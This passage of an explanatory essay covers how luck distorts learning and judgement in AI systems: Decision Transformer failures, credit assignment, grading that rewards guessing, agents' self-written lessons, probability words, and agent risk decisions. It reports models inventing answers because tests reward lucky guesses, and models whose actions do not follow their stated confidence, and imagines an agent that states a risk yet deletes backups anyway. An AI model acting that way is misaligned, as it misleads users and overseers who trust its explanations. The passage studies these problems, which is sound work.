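Some systems, such as the Decision Transformer, do not estimate values. Their developers collect many past runs, label each with its return, and train the system to predict the next action given that return. A user then asks for a high return to get good results. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that this method can fail badly when results depend on chance.

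In 100 past runs of the choice between 6 for certain and the gamble, on average 50 are safe choices that returned 6, 25 are gambles that returned 10, and 25 are gambles that returned 0. If a user asks for a return of 10, the system gambles every time, because only gambles returned 10 in the past, and it gets 5 on average. If the user asks for 6, the system makes the safe choice and gets 6, which is more than it averages when asked for 10.

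More data doesn't help. Even in a million runs, every return of 10 comes from gambling, so the system correctly learns which action precedes a return of 10. But it wrongly treats gambling as a reliable way to get 10, when gambling leads to 0 just as often.

The same thing can happen to a developer who keeps only the most successful runs and trains a system to copy them. The best 25 of these 100 runs are all winning gambles. Strict selection favours risky actions because only they can produce the most extreme results. Keeping every run that returned at least 6 would work better here, because two-thirds of those runs are safe choices.

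Paster and colleagues suggest labelling runs with average returns instead of the returns they happened to get. In the example, every gamble gets the label 5, whether it won or lost, and every safe choice gets 6. The highest return a user can ask for is then 6, and the system makes the safe choice to get it. Paster and colleagues tested this on a gambling task, Connect Four and the number puzzle 2048. The idea fits Qiu and colleagues' flight-booking experiment, in which models learned more from a program's well-founded guesses than from the correct answers.

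### What would have happened otherwise

Another way to reduce luck's influence is to use information learned only after the event. Mesnard and colleagues point out that Alice didn't know how good Megan was before the game, so an ordinary baseline reflects a teammate of average strength and an even chance of winning. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, that baseline is 0 and Alice's moves get the full credit of +1. After the game, she knows that Megan is strong and that the team would probably have won anyway. A baseline that includes this knowledge is close to 1, so Alice's moves get almost no credit for the win.

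The extra information must not depend on Alice's own actions. If the baseline included the final score, it would always equal the return, and no action would get any credit. Mesnard and colleagues prove that when the extra information meets this condition, the credits stay correct on average and their mean squared size is no larger than before. Their system learns what to extract from the rest of a run, under a constraint meant to keep out information about its own action.

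In the example with the gamble, suppose a coin decides the result, and the system sees how the coin landed even when it plays safe. If the coin landed on the winning side, gambling pays 10 and playing safe pays 6, so the baseline is 8. Gambling gets a credit of +2 and playing safe gets −2. If the coin landed on the losing side, the baseline is 3, so gambling gets −3 and playing safe gets +3. The average credits are still −0.5 for gambling and +0.5 for playing safe, but the mean squared credit falls from 12.75 to 6.5.

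However, a winning gamble still gets positive credit, because gambling was the better move given that coin toss. Pan and Schölkopf's method gives gambling −0.5 every time. Both methods should eventually teach the system to play safe, but only Pan and Schölkopf's evaluates each decision by the information available to the system at the time, which is how we would want to judge a careful surgeon whose patient dies.

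*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the idea of replaying events. In one example, a coin toss adds 100 or nothing to the return, while the system's action adds 1 or nothing. The returns have a standard deviation of about 50, which hides an effect of 1 almost completely. But if the system replays the same toss with the other action, the two returns differ by exactly 1. The method repeats such comparisons with different combinations of actions replaced. It then divides the credit using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a group's earnings according to what each member adds.

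They also designed a test of whether a method can distinguish skill from luck. The system makes a long series of choices, the first of which leads to either a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the last choice decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal chance whatever the system does. The researchers think a good method should give the first choice more credit in a skilful run than in a lucky one, and give the last choice in a lucky run no credit.

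None of the earlier methods in the comparison both gave no credit to the last choice in a lucky run and favoured the skill branch. The ordinary advantage correctly did the first but not the second. This follows from its definition. While the system still makes its last choice at random, it averages 0.5 on either branch, so choosing the skill branch gains it nothing yet. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether credit should reflect how the system plays now or how well it could play.

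Li and colleagues then compared how well the methods learned a 100-step version of the task. Without added noise in the rewards, several earlier methods did at least as well as the new one. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3, the new method outperformed all the others, and two standard algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO, failed. In a separate test, only the first of 100 actions mattered and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The new method succeeded in every run, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%.

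These tasks are tiny and artificial, and the method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier point and continue with a different action. That is easy to arrange in a board game, but an agent that emails a customer can't find out how the customer would have responded to a different email.

### Tests that reward lucky guesses

Language models face a simpler version of the problem when a grader marks each answer as right or wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such grading encourages models to make things up. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

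Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess that is correct with probability p scores p on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers would get about one right on average and about 364 wrong. Its average score would still be higher than that of a model that says "I don't know" every time.

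Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades answers on a scale, but an answer with invented details may still score higher than an admission of uncertainty.

They propose to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, the penalty is t / (1 − t), and the average score for answering is

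p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The average score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should say that it doesn't know. Some school exams have used similar penalties for the same reason.

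The proof that guessing raises a model's expected test score is simple and correct, but it doesn't show what models learn. A test influences a model only if developers use similar grading in training or use test scores to choose between versions of the model. Both are plausible. For example, reasoning training rewards correct final answers, and a model that reasons badly about a question with four possible answers will still pick the right one about a quarter of the time. If the reward applies to everything the model wrote, it strengthens the bad reasoning too, much as Alice's mistakes get credit for Megan's goal.

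Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, makes the stronger claim that this later training destroys a model's calibration. But *AIA Forecaster* and the other forecasting systems described earlier suggest that developers can get good probabilities from a trained model, though partly with statistical corrections. Graders' judgments of style may add to the problem, since training on people's preferences can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025). Progress is still possible despite incentives to guess, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made things up significantly less often than earlier models.

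### Lessons that agents write for themselves

Some agents learn without further training by having the language model write a lesson after each run, save it as text, and read it before later runs. One such system, ReasoningBank, gives the model different instructions after successes and failures. After a failure, it instructs the model to think about why the run failed and how to prevent that next time. But if a good decision failed by chance, there is nothing to fix, and a lesson that blames the decision would put outcome bias into the agent's memory.

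Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this using 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that did the same job at the same cost. A log showed each tool's success rate over 180 to 365 past runs, which was 80% to 93% for the better tool and 50% to 70% for the worse one.

For every task, Nakayashiki wrote four versions of a previous run, in which an agent used either the better or the worse tool and either succeeded or failed. The failures were temporary errors that gave no information about the tool's reliability. In one sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs, or 84.2%. Another failure would lower that to 83.8%, still well above the other tool's 60.4%.

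A model read one of these runs and wrote a lesson, following a slightly adapted version of ReasoningBank's instructions. In a new session, the same model saw the log, the previous run's result and one saved note, then chose a tool for the next run. The note was either the lesson it had written from that run, a lesson it had written from the opposite result, an irrelevant fact about the task, or an unexplained order to use the worse tool. The model always had the log, so it could check any lesson against the evidence.

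Eleven models gave 90,084 usable answers in October 2026. Nakayashiki had already published the tasks, the code and the planned analysis, which rules out choosing a method to suit the results.

After a chance failure of the better tool, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs if they had read the lesson from that failure. With an irrelevant note, they did so in only 0.4%. The main measure also subtracts the small differences that appeared after successes:

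(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6 points. Reading about a failure alone rarely put the models off the better tool (0.4%), whereas the older models in Horowitz and Plonsky's study usually avoided an option for one round after it lost. The lesson alone wasn't enough either, because models that read it after a reported success chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of runs. The models went wrong when they saw the failure and the lesson together.

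If we take the middle of each range, the better tool succeeds roughly 26 percentage points more often than the worse one. Switching in an extra 11% of runs would therefore lower the success rate by about 3 points, and only in runs that follow a failure. This is a small loss for one lesson, but an agent that saves hundreds of lessons might lose more.

### When a failure might mean something

In half of the tasks, the log also included a note that failures were independent one-off events and that the next run had always started normally. The effect was 4.2 points in these tasks and 18.1 points in the others. The two groups contained different tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that the note reduced the effect.

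If nothing in the log indicates that failures are independent, a recent error could be a sign that the tool is down, and the models' switching might be sensible. Switching is a mistake when the log rules this out, so only the 4.2 points are clearly errors.

Even in the other tasks, the lesson gave the model no new evidence, because the model had written it from a run whose result it could already see. But the new session's only information about the note was that it came from earlier runs, so it might have been reasonable to treat the advice as based on wider experience. A label showing how many runs a lesson is based on would remove this justification, though Nakayashiki didn't test one.

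### Differences between models

The average hides very large differences. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one, with lessons written under the original instructions and under two alternatives:

| Model | Original instructions | Added note about judging decisions | One instruction for all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
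| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

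With an irrelevant note, every model scored zero except Qwen 3.8 Max, which scored 4.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in this comparison and were also the two most coherent models in Potash's test. Coherent models may be harder to mislead, but two models are too few to establish this.

Each model read only its own lessons, so the results don't show whether the weaker models wrote worse lessons or read them less carefully. The examples suggest that both can happen. After one chance failure, Claude Opus 5.5 called it "expected variance" and wrote that future runs should keep using the more reliable tool. In a similar case, Grok 4.7 wrote that an agent should not choose a tool from long-run averages alone, which is bad advice when those averages are the best evidence available.

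After a backup failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a more reasonable lesson, which was to try the other backup tool straight away, in the same run, if the first one fails. This could have helped after a failure, but in the new session Qwen applied it to the start of the next run and chose the worse tool, even though its stated reason mentioned that failures were independent.

Searching lessons for the name of the worse tool wouldn't catch these problems. Claude Opus 5.5 named that tool in 67% of the lessons it wrote after a chance failure, and none of them misled it. Grok 4.7 named it in none of its lessons, yet it switched in 10.5% of runs.

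How often a model obeyed the unexplained order to use the worse tool didn't predict the results either. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max often obeyed it, but Kimi K3 never did and Grok 4.7 did so in only 4 of 1,024 answers. Kimi and Grok still followed misleading lessons they had written themselves. A developer who tests an agent's memory only by planting bad instructions would wrongly conclude that these two models are safe from this error.

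### Lucky successes and partial remedies

A lucky success hardly ever led the models to favor the worse tool, though outcome bias should work in that direction too. After the worse tool succeeded, the models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% of runs with an irrelevant note. The main measure was 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to showing an effect, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note. The typical error here was to give up on a good option after one failure, whereas the models in Lee and colleagues' slot-machine experiment kept betting after losses.

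Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference, since they call for a change after a failure but not after a success. The log may also have helped the models, because it showed that the worse tool was worse. A difference between the scripts may also have contributed. The agent that used the better tool gave the tool's reliability as its reason, while the agent that used the worse tool gave no reason, which left less to base a lesson on. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

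Both alternative instructions in the table reduced the problem on average. The added note told the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. This comes close to defining how to avoid outcome bias, but it helped Qwen 3.8 Max only a little and Mistral Large 4 not at all. The other alternative worked better for most models. It used the same instruction after both successes and failures, and invited the model to say if nothing needed to change. Since it made both changes at once, it isn't clear which helped.

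A remedy could also make an agent too slow to learn. Every failure in the experiment was meaningless, so an agent that ignored all failures would have got a perfect score. A real tool can break or get worse, and an agent that treats each error as bad luck will keep using it. Nakayashiki did not test whether the new instructions would stop models from noticing such a change.

*Lessons from Luck* has a single author, and nobody has repeated the experiment yet. Its tasks are artificial, with only two tools and unusually complete records. Each model read a single lesson once and named a tool without running it, whereas real agents build up many lessons, look up the ones that seem relevant, and often have no reliable log to check them against. Nakayashiki also didn't include a note that restated the failure without giving advice, so some of the effect may come from reading about the same failure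 twice.

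## What can go wrong when people and models talk about chance?

Bad wording can mislead an agent learning from a lesson or a person taking advice, even when the judgement behind it is sound. Suppose a user describes a symptom and a model replies that a serious illness is "unlikely". The user takes this to mean a 10% chance, but the model uses the word for chances of about 30%. A test would cost the user $200, counting time and discomfort, and finding the illness early would be worth $1,000 to them. At 10%, the test is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 on average, so the user skips it. At 30%, it is worth $300, so if the model's estimate is accurate, the user should have had the test.

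### What "unlikely" means to a model

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". Each model rated every expression ten times. The researchers compared these ratings with people's average ratings from a 1990 summary of 20 earlier studies.

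The models' average ratings put the words in the same order as people's and came very close to them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Most models rated the other expressions higher than people did. The size of the difference is easiest to see in pairs of opposites, whose ratings would add up to 100 if the words were mirror images:

| Pair | Sum of people's ratings | Sum of models' ratings | Average difference per word |
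|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible, certain | 98 | 99.9 | 1.0 |
| Very unlikely, very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 |
| Improbable, probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 |
| Unlikely, likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 |

So the typical gap for "unlikely" is probably closer to 5 points than to the 20 in the example. The test is worth having when the chance of illness is above 20%, so a 5-point underestimate would lead a user to the wrong choice only if the model's estimate was between 20% and 25%. Some models differed from people much more than the average model did, especially the small Qwen and Llama models.

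The widest gap was for "possible", which the models rated at about 51 on average and people at about 37. Some people take the word to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%, so it can cause confusion even when no AI is involved.

Petridis and colleagues point out that the harm depends on what the word describes. A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may be too reassured, while one who reads that recovery is "unlikely" may lose too much hope. The models may inflate their ratings more for negative words like "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the difference was only about 2 points and the evidence for it is weak.

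Asking for an explanation made most models' ratings steadier but didn't make them match people's. It also caused some strange mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes rated "impossible" at 50%, and at least once at 90%. GPT-OSS-20B rated "almost certain" at 1 because it was judging how likely anyone was to type the prompt.

The researchers also tested whether models translate consistently between numbers and words. They gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked the same model to turn that word back into a number. If 70 becomes "likely" and "likely" becomes 75, the error is 5. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of about 25. The average error was 4.5 for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Four small models had average errors above 25.

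Even a perfectly consistent model would make some errors if it used only a few numbers. With k evenly spaced values, each covers a range of 100/k points, and the average distance from the middle of that range is a quarter of its width, or 25/k. GPT-5.5 used 15 values, so at least 1.7 points of its error were unavoidable. A model can also be very consistent and still use language differently from its user.

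These tests used words without context. A model that rates "unlikely" at 25% in a word test may use it only for much smaller risks when describing a drug, as the leaflets in its training data might. The human ratings are also decades old, and usage may have changed since.

Older models differed from people too. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 123 people on 17 expressions of uncertainty. GPT-3.5's ratings differed significantly from people's on 11 of them and GPT-4's on 12. GPT-4's median rating differed from people's by 10 points for "unlikely" and 15 points for "likely". Asking in Chinese instead of English changed the median rating for "we doubt" by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5, though the Chinese phrase may not be an exact equivalent.

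### When a model disagrees with the speaker

A model also has to interpret other people's probability words. When a user pastes in a letter from a specialist, for example, the model has to work out how sure the specialist is, regardless of its own view.

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested this with sentences in which a named speaker believes it is "likely" or "doubtful" that something is true. Some of the statements were impossible to check, such as that the speaker's boss has two pets. Others were general-knowledge claims, such as what the capital of Peru is, and half of these were false. Ten models and a group of people estimated how likely the *speaker* thought each statement was.

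In a first experiment, which used only uncheckable statements, people gave a number for each expression. The researchers scored each answer by the share of those people who had given the same number for the same expression. On the uncheckable statements, seven of the ten models scored higher than the average person because they usually gave the most common answer. On general-knowledge statements, the models' scores fell by an average of 4.3 points, more than a fifth of their original level, while people's scores fell by 0.9 points.

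The models' own beliefs affected their answers. On average, the six best models estimated the speaker's confidence to be 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, even though the speakers had used the same words. For "possible", Belem and colleagues report a gap of 49.5 points. They repeated the test with 400 school science statements and found gaps of about 6 to 17 points in nine of the ten models.

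This can also change what a model writes. ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages in which scientists called their conclusion "probable". When the conclusion was that human activity drives climate change, ChatGPT wrote that the scientists "conclude" it. When it was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, ChatGPT wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link". The second headline makes the scientists sound less sure than they were. A warning that the vaccine claim is false would be better for readers, but the headline doesn't include one. Similarly, if a model assigns a low probability to a specialist's opinion, it could lead a patient to think that the specialist doubts it too.

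### Expecting people to be rational

Models can also misjudge the people they are talking to. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict which of two gambles a person would choose. They compared the predictions with people's real choices in 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

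When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the higher expected value. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o in effect predicted that people would choose what they *should* choose if they cared only about the average payoff. Part of the gap arises because its predictions were all-or-nothing, while people often split 60 to 40 or so. But its predictions also had a correlation of only 0.61 with people's real choices, much lower than their correlation with the rule.

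Without written steps, GPT-4o's predictions correlated only weakly with expected value (0.28), but they matched people's choices no better than with them (0.48). GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

Expecting too much of people can backfire, as a number-guessing game shows. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and in a common version the winner is whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best guess about 33. If everyone expected this and guessed 33, the best guess would be 22, and so on down to zero. But if the other players stop this reasoning early and the average is 36, the winning number is 24, and someone who picks 0 will probably lose.

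In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had models play a game of this kind. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost by playing "too smart", because they overestimated how logical their opponents were.

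Newer models still have trouble predicting people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models play the two-thirds game against records of real players, and the best won only 17% of sessions. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, was one of the models that reached 17%, while the newer reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol won 8% and 10%. Overthinking could explain those lower scores, but Claude Opus 5 won 16%, and win rates alone don't show whether a model guessed too low.

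The same benchmark tested predictions of individual people's moves in several economic games. Even when given a person's earlier moves, the most accurate model, Claude Opus 5, was off by an average of 17.7 points on a 100-point scale. The leading general-purpose models' predictions also varied too little, with only 53% to 70% of the spread of people's real answers. Models' everyday probability judgements showed the same lack of variety. The newer models still misjudge people, although these results don't show that they consistently overestimate how rational people are.

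### What a lottery ticket says about its buyer

A model that expects rational choices may draw the wrong conclusion from an ordinary purchase. Suppose a user spends $2 on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying $100, for an average loss of $1. The model is trying to work out whether the user wants only the money or also gets $3 worth of enjoyment from playing, and it starts out treating the two as equally likely.

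Psychologists often model such inferences by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose the better option. For a choice between buying and not buying, the equation that Liu and colleagues describe becomes

P(buy) = e^U / (e^U + 1)

where U is how much better off the user expects to be after buying, here in dollars. For a user who only wants money, U is −1 and the chance of buying is 27%. For one who also enjoys playing, U is 2 and the chance is 88%. By Bayes's rule, the purchase raises the probability that the user enjoys playing from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 77%.

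If the user overweights the 1% chance, as in the earlier example of probability weighting, the ticket seems to be worth $5.50. U is then 3.5 even without enjoyment, and the chance of buying is 97%. With enjoyment, the chance is nearly 100%. Since the user would almost certainly buy the ticket either way, the purchase is very weak evidence of enjoyment and raises its probability only to 51%.

The model that assumed people choose rationally would conclude that the user plays for fun and might suggest another lottery. If the user wanted the money, it would have been more helpful to say that the ticket loses $1 on average.

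A friend could easily make the same mistake. In another part of the study, models and people judged how strongly someone's choice between bundles of sweets suggested that they liked a particular sweet. Both reasoned as if the chooser were rational, and GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97. A model's misreading of a choice may therefore sound natural to the user and be harder to notice.

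Models can misread why people make the choices they do. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. People had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, and 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. The obvious explanation is that they wanted more money. Yet GPT-4o concluded every time that people preferred Tenits, and both models then tended to favour Tenits in their own choices. When the researchers swapped the names, the models did the same with Tanas. A model that makes this mistake could assume that a user who picked the cheaper of two insurance policies did so out of loyalty to the insurer.

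### Lucky numbers, betting systems and fortune-telling

Models that copy other people's choices could also cause problems when a user asks about a popular way to gamble. In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih told models that most people in a study had either turned down or accepted bets with possible losses. The models' choices moved in the same direction, and by about as much when the study had 43 participants as when it had 10,583. A model that responds this way might give too much weight to a betting system that "worked" for a few dozen people, though the experiment didn't involve betting systems or superstitions.

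A good answer about beliefs in luck can explain them without endorsing them. For example, many people in China consider 8 lucky because the word for it sounds like the word for getting rich. A model can say this, and help someone fill in a lottery ticket with eights, without suggesting that the number improves their odds. Eights don't change the odds of winning, though a winner with popular numbers is more likely to share the jackpot.

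Betting systems need more care because they can seem to work. One of the best known is to bet $10 on red at roulette and double the bet after every loss until red comes up. A player who can afford six bets wins $10 unless all six lose, which happens (19/37)⁶ = 1.834% of the time on a European wheel. The six bets add up to $630, so the average result is

0.98166 × $10 − 0.01834 × $630 = −$1.74

The player comes out ahead more than 98% of the time but loses money on average. If a model's answer is only that the system "usually works", the answer is true but is bad advice, because it leaves out the average loss.

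How a model should respond to a request for fortune-telling depends more on the context than on the odds. A user who asks for a tarot reading at a party probably wants the traditional meaning of the cards, and a model can play along. If the same user asks whether the cards mean they can skip a medical scan, playing along would amount to endorsing a belief in tarot.

### When to calculate and when to console

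People generally prefer to express uncertainty in words, which are good enough for many purposes. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella doesn't need to know whether "probably" means 65% or 75%, and an exact figure can make a rough guess look more precise than it is. When a decision depends on the number, a model can give both a word and a number, such as "unlikely, about 3 in 10". The user with the symptom could then see that the test was worth having. Counts like this also make risks easier to reason about, as they did for the adults and children in Schulze and Hertwig's experiments.

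Petridis and colleagues cite earlier research finding that longer explanations make people more confident in a model's answers, whether or not the answers are correct.

A model's task also affects how human its sense of chance should be. Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models to behave as people do and to reason as people expect. A model that simulates customers in a market study should overvalue lottery tickets if real customers do. A model that advises one of those customers should take this tendency into account but not overvalue the tickets itself.

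Consoling someone after bad luck takes both sympathy and some talk of the odds. A patient whose operation failed despite a 90% success rate is unlikely to feel better after a lecture on expected value. They may want someone to recognise that they were cruelly unlucky. But the odds can also comfort them, because they show that the decision was a good one and that the patient has no reason to blame themselves.

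A sympathetic reply can do harm if it misstates the odds. Someone who has put $500 into the slot machine described earlier and lost it all has been unlucky, because the average loss on that amount is $50. A model can say so, but it should not add that their luck is bound to turn, because the average loss on another $500 is also $50.

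## Could differences from human probability judgement make AI systems less safe?

A user can ignore bad advice about a slot machine, but an agent that misjudges a risk may act before anyone notices. A common worry is that AI systems lack people's intuitive sense of probability. A system without it could calculate probabilities exactly, or it could talk fluently about odds but not act on them. A system with it might also make the errors people make. These three kinds of system would fail in different ways.

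### One decision, three systems

Suppose an agent manages a company's data storage and could permanently delete some old backups, which would save $500. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they hold the only copy of the customer records, and losing those would cost $2 million. Deleting the backups has an expected value of

$500 − 0.001 × $2,000,000 = −$1,500

so the agent shouldn't do it straight away. It could also pay an engineer $50 to check the backups first. If the check is reliable, this option is worth about $450, because the backups are nearly always safe to delete.

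The exact calculator pays for the check, but it can choose badly if its inputs are wrong. If it has missed a relevant fact and puts the risk at 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $20, which is less than the price of the check, so it skips the check and deletes the backups. A person might hesitate because destroying backups feels wrong, but the calculator considers only the expected loss.

An AI system that talks fluently about probability could write that the risk is 1 in 1,000 and that an engineer should look first, then delete the backups anyway. Anyone who read its explanations without watching its actions would be reassured.

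How the system with human errors reacts to a risk depends on how it learned about it. If it reads a warning, it probably exaggerates the danger. Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 estimate of γ for losses was 0.69, which makes a 0.1% chance count as about 0.8%, so the system runs the check. But if it has already deleted 500 similar sets of backups, each with a 0.1% risk, there is a 61% chance that nothing has ever gone wrong. People who learn from experience tend to underweight rare losses, as they did in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment. The system may therefore skip the check, and it becomes more dangerous the longer it goes without a loss.

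### Do models act on the odds they state?

Some models clearly resemble the fluent speaker. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models either answer a question or decline. The researchers scored the answers much as Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a penalty of λ points for each wrong one, and varied λ up to 100. A model should answer only if its confidence is at least

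λ / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 10 calls for 91% confidence and a penalty of 100 for 99%.

The models answered nearly every question, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%. With penalties of 10 or more, it made the decision its confidence implied only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

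When the researchers applied the rule to the models' stated confidence afterwards, all ten models scored better, but their scores were still below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The models also needed more accurate confidence estimates, because the ones they stated were much too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% and was off by about 50 percentage points.

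In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found a much closer match in stronger models. They asked nine models about patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and the likely results of social science experiments. Each model estimated probabilities and, in separate prompts, made decisions. Some prompts told it to act if the probability was above a threshold between 5% and 33%. Others set the same threshold through penalties for errors or the payoffs of a bet. For a threshold of 20%, a missed case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or a bet could win 4 points or lose 1.

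GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plotted, followed the instructions most closely, and the wording had little effect on it. Weaker models shifted with the wording and often bet only at a higher probability. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) reports a similar trend in medical diagnosis, where stated probabilities often left out information that affected the models' decisions, but the omissions were small in the strongest models.

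So the fluent speaker describes weaker models better than it describes the best ones. But Smolin and Wilder's lowest threshold was 5%, 50 times the risk in the backup example. A model that acts sensibly at 5% may not do so at 0.1%.

It also matters which copy of a model a supervisor asks. Smolin and Wilder had two models write out their reasoning about the same case several separate times, and asked for probabilities after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from which reasoning the model had written. A fresh copy of an agent's model may therefore estimate the risk of a deletion differently from the copy about to carry it out.

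An AI system's stated probability can be wrong even when it matches what the system does. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, because a model can be more confident in the answers it gives than in those it withholds and still fail to become more careful as the penalty rises. If the same is true of risk estimates, a low estimate may mean only that the agent is ready to act.

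### Pascal's mugging

An exact calculator has another weakness, which better data may not cure. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a mugger who has no weapon and instead promises Pascal an enormous reward in return for his wallet. Suppose an agent with a budget receives a message that asks for 100 units of money and promises a trillion in return. The agent puts the chance that the sender will pay at one in a billion. The expected value of the promise is

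0.000000001 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 1,000

which is ten times the price, so the calculator pays. If it lowers the probability to one in a trillion, the sender can promise a quadrillion and the expected value is 1,000 again. The agent is safe only if the probability falls about as fast as the promise grows. Larger promises are less believable, but it's hard to show that belief should always fall that quickly.

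The same arithmetic can stop useful work. Someone might claim that deleting the backups has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The expected loss of $1,000 would outweigh the $500 saving. Someone else could invent an equally unlikely disaster from keeping them, and the decision would then depend on the least reliable numbers.

A simple answer is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) mentions this as one form of risk aversion. There is a good practical case for it, because nobody can check an estimate of one in a billion against experience, and an agent that acts on such estimates will almost certainly lose. If it pays 1,000 senders, it spends 100,000 units for about a one-in-a-million chance of getting anything back.

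The objection is that any cut-off produces inconsistent choices. Suppose an agent ignores risks below 1 in a million, and an operation has a 1 in 2 million chance of disaster each time it runs. The agent would approve each run separately, but it would refuse to approve 2 million runs together, because the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%.

Whether the agent ignores a risk also depends on how someone describes it. A 1 in 500,000 chance of a data breach is above the cut-off, but if someone divides it into ten kinds of breach, each with a 1 in 5 million chance, the agent ignores them all.

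Applying the cut-off to everything an agent will ever do, instead of to one decision at a time, avoids the first problem. But someone then has to decide which actions to group together, including whether to group actions across the thousands of copies of an agent that a company may run. Most people would turn the mugger away without this analysis, which is a point in favour of human intuition, although many of them also act on tiny probabilities when they buy lottery tickets.

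### Whose attitude to risk?

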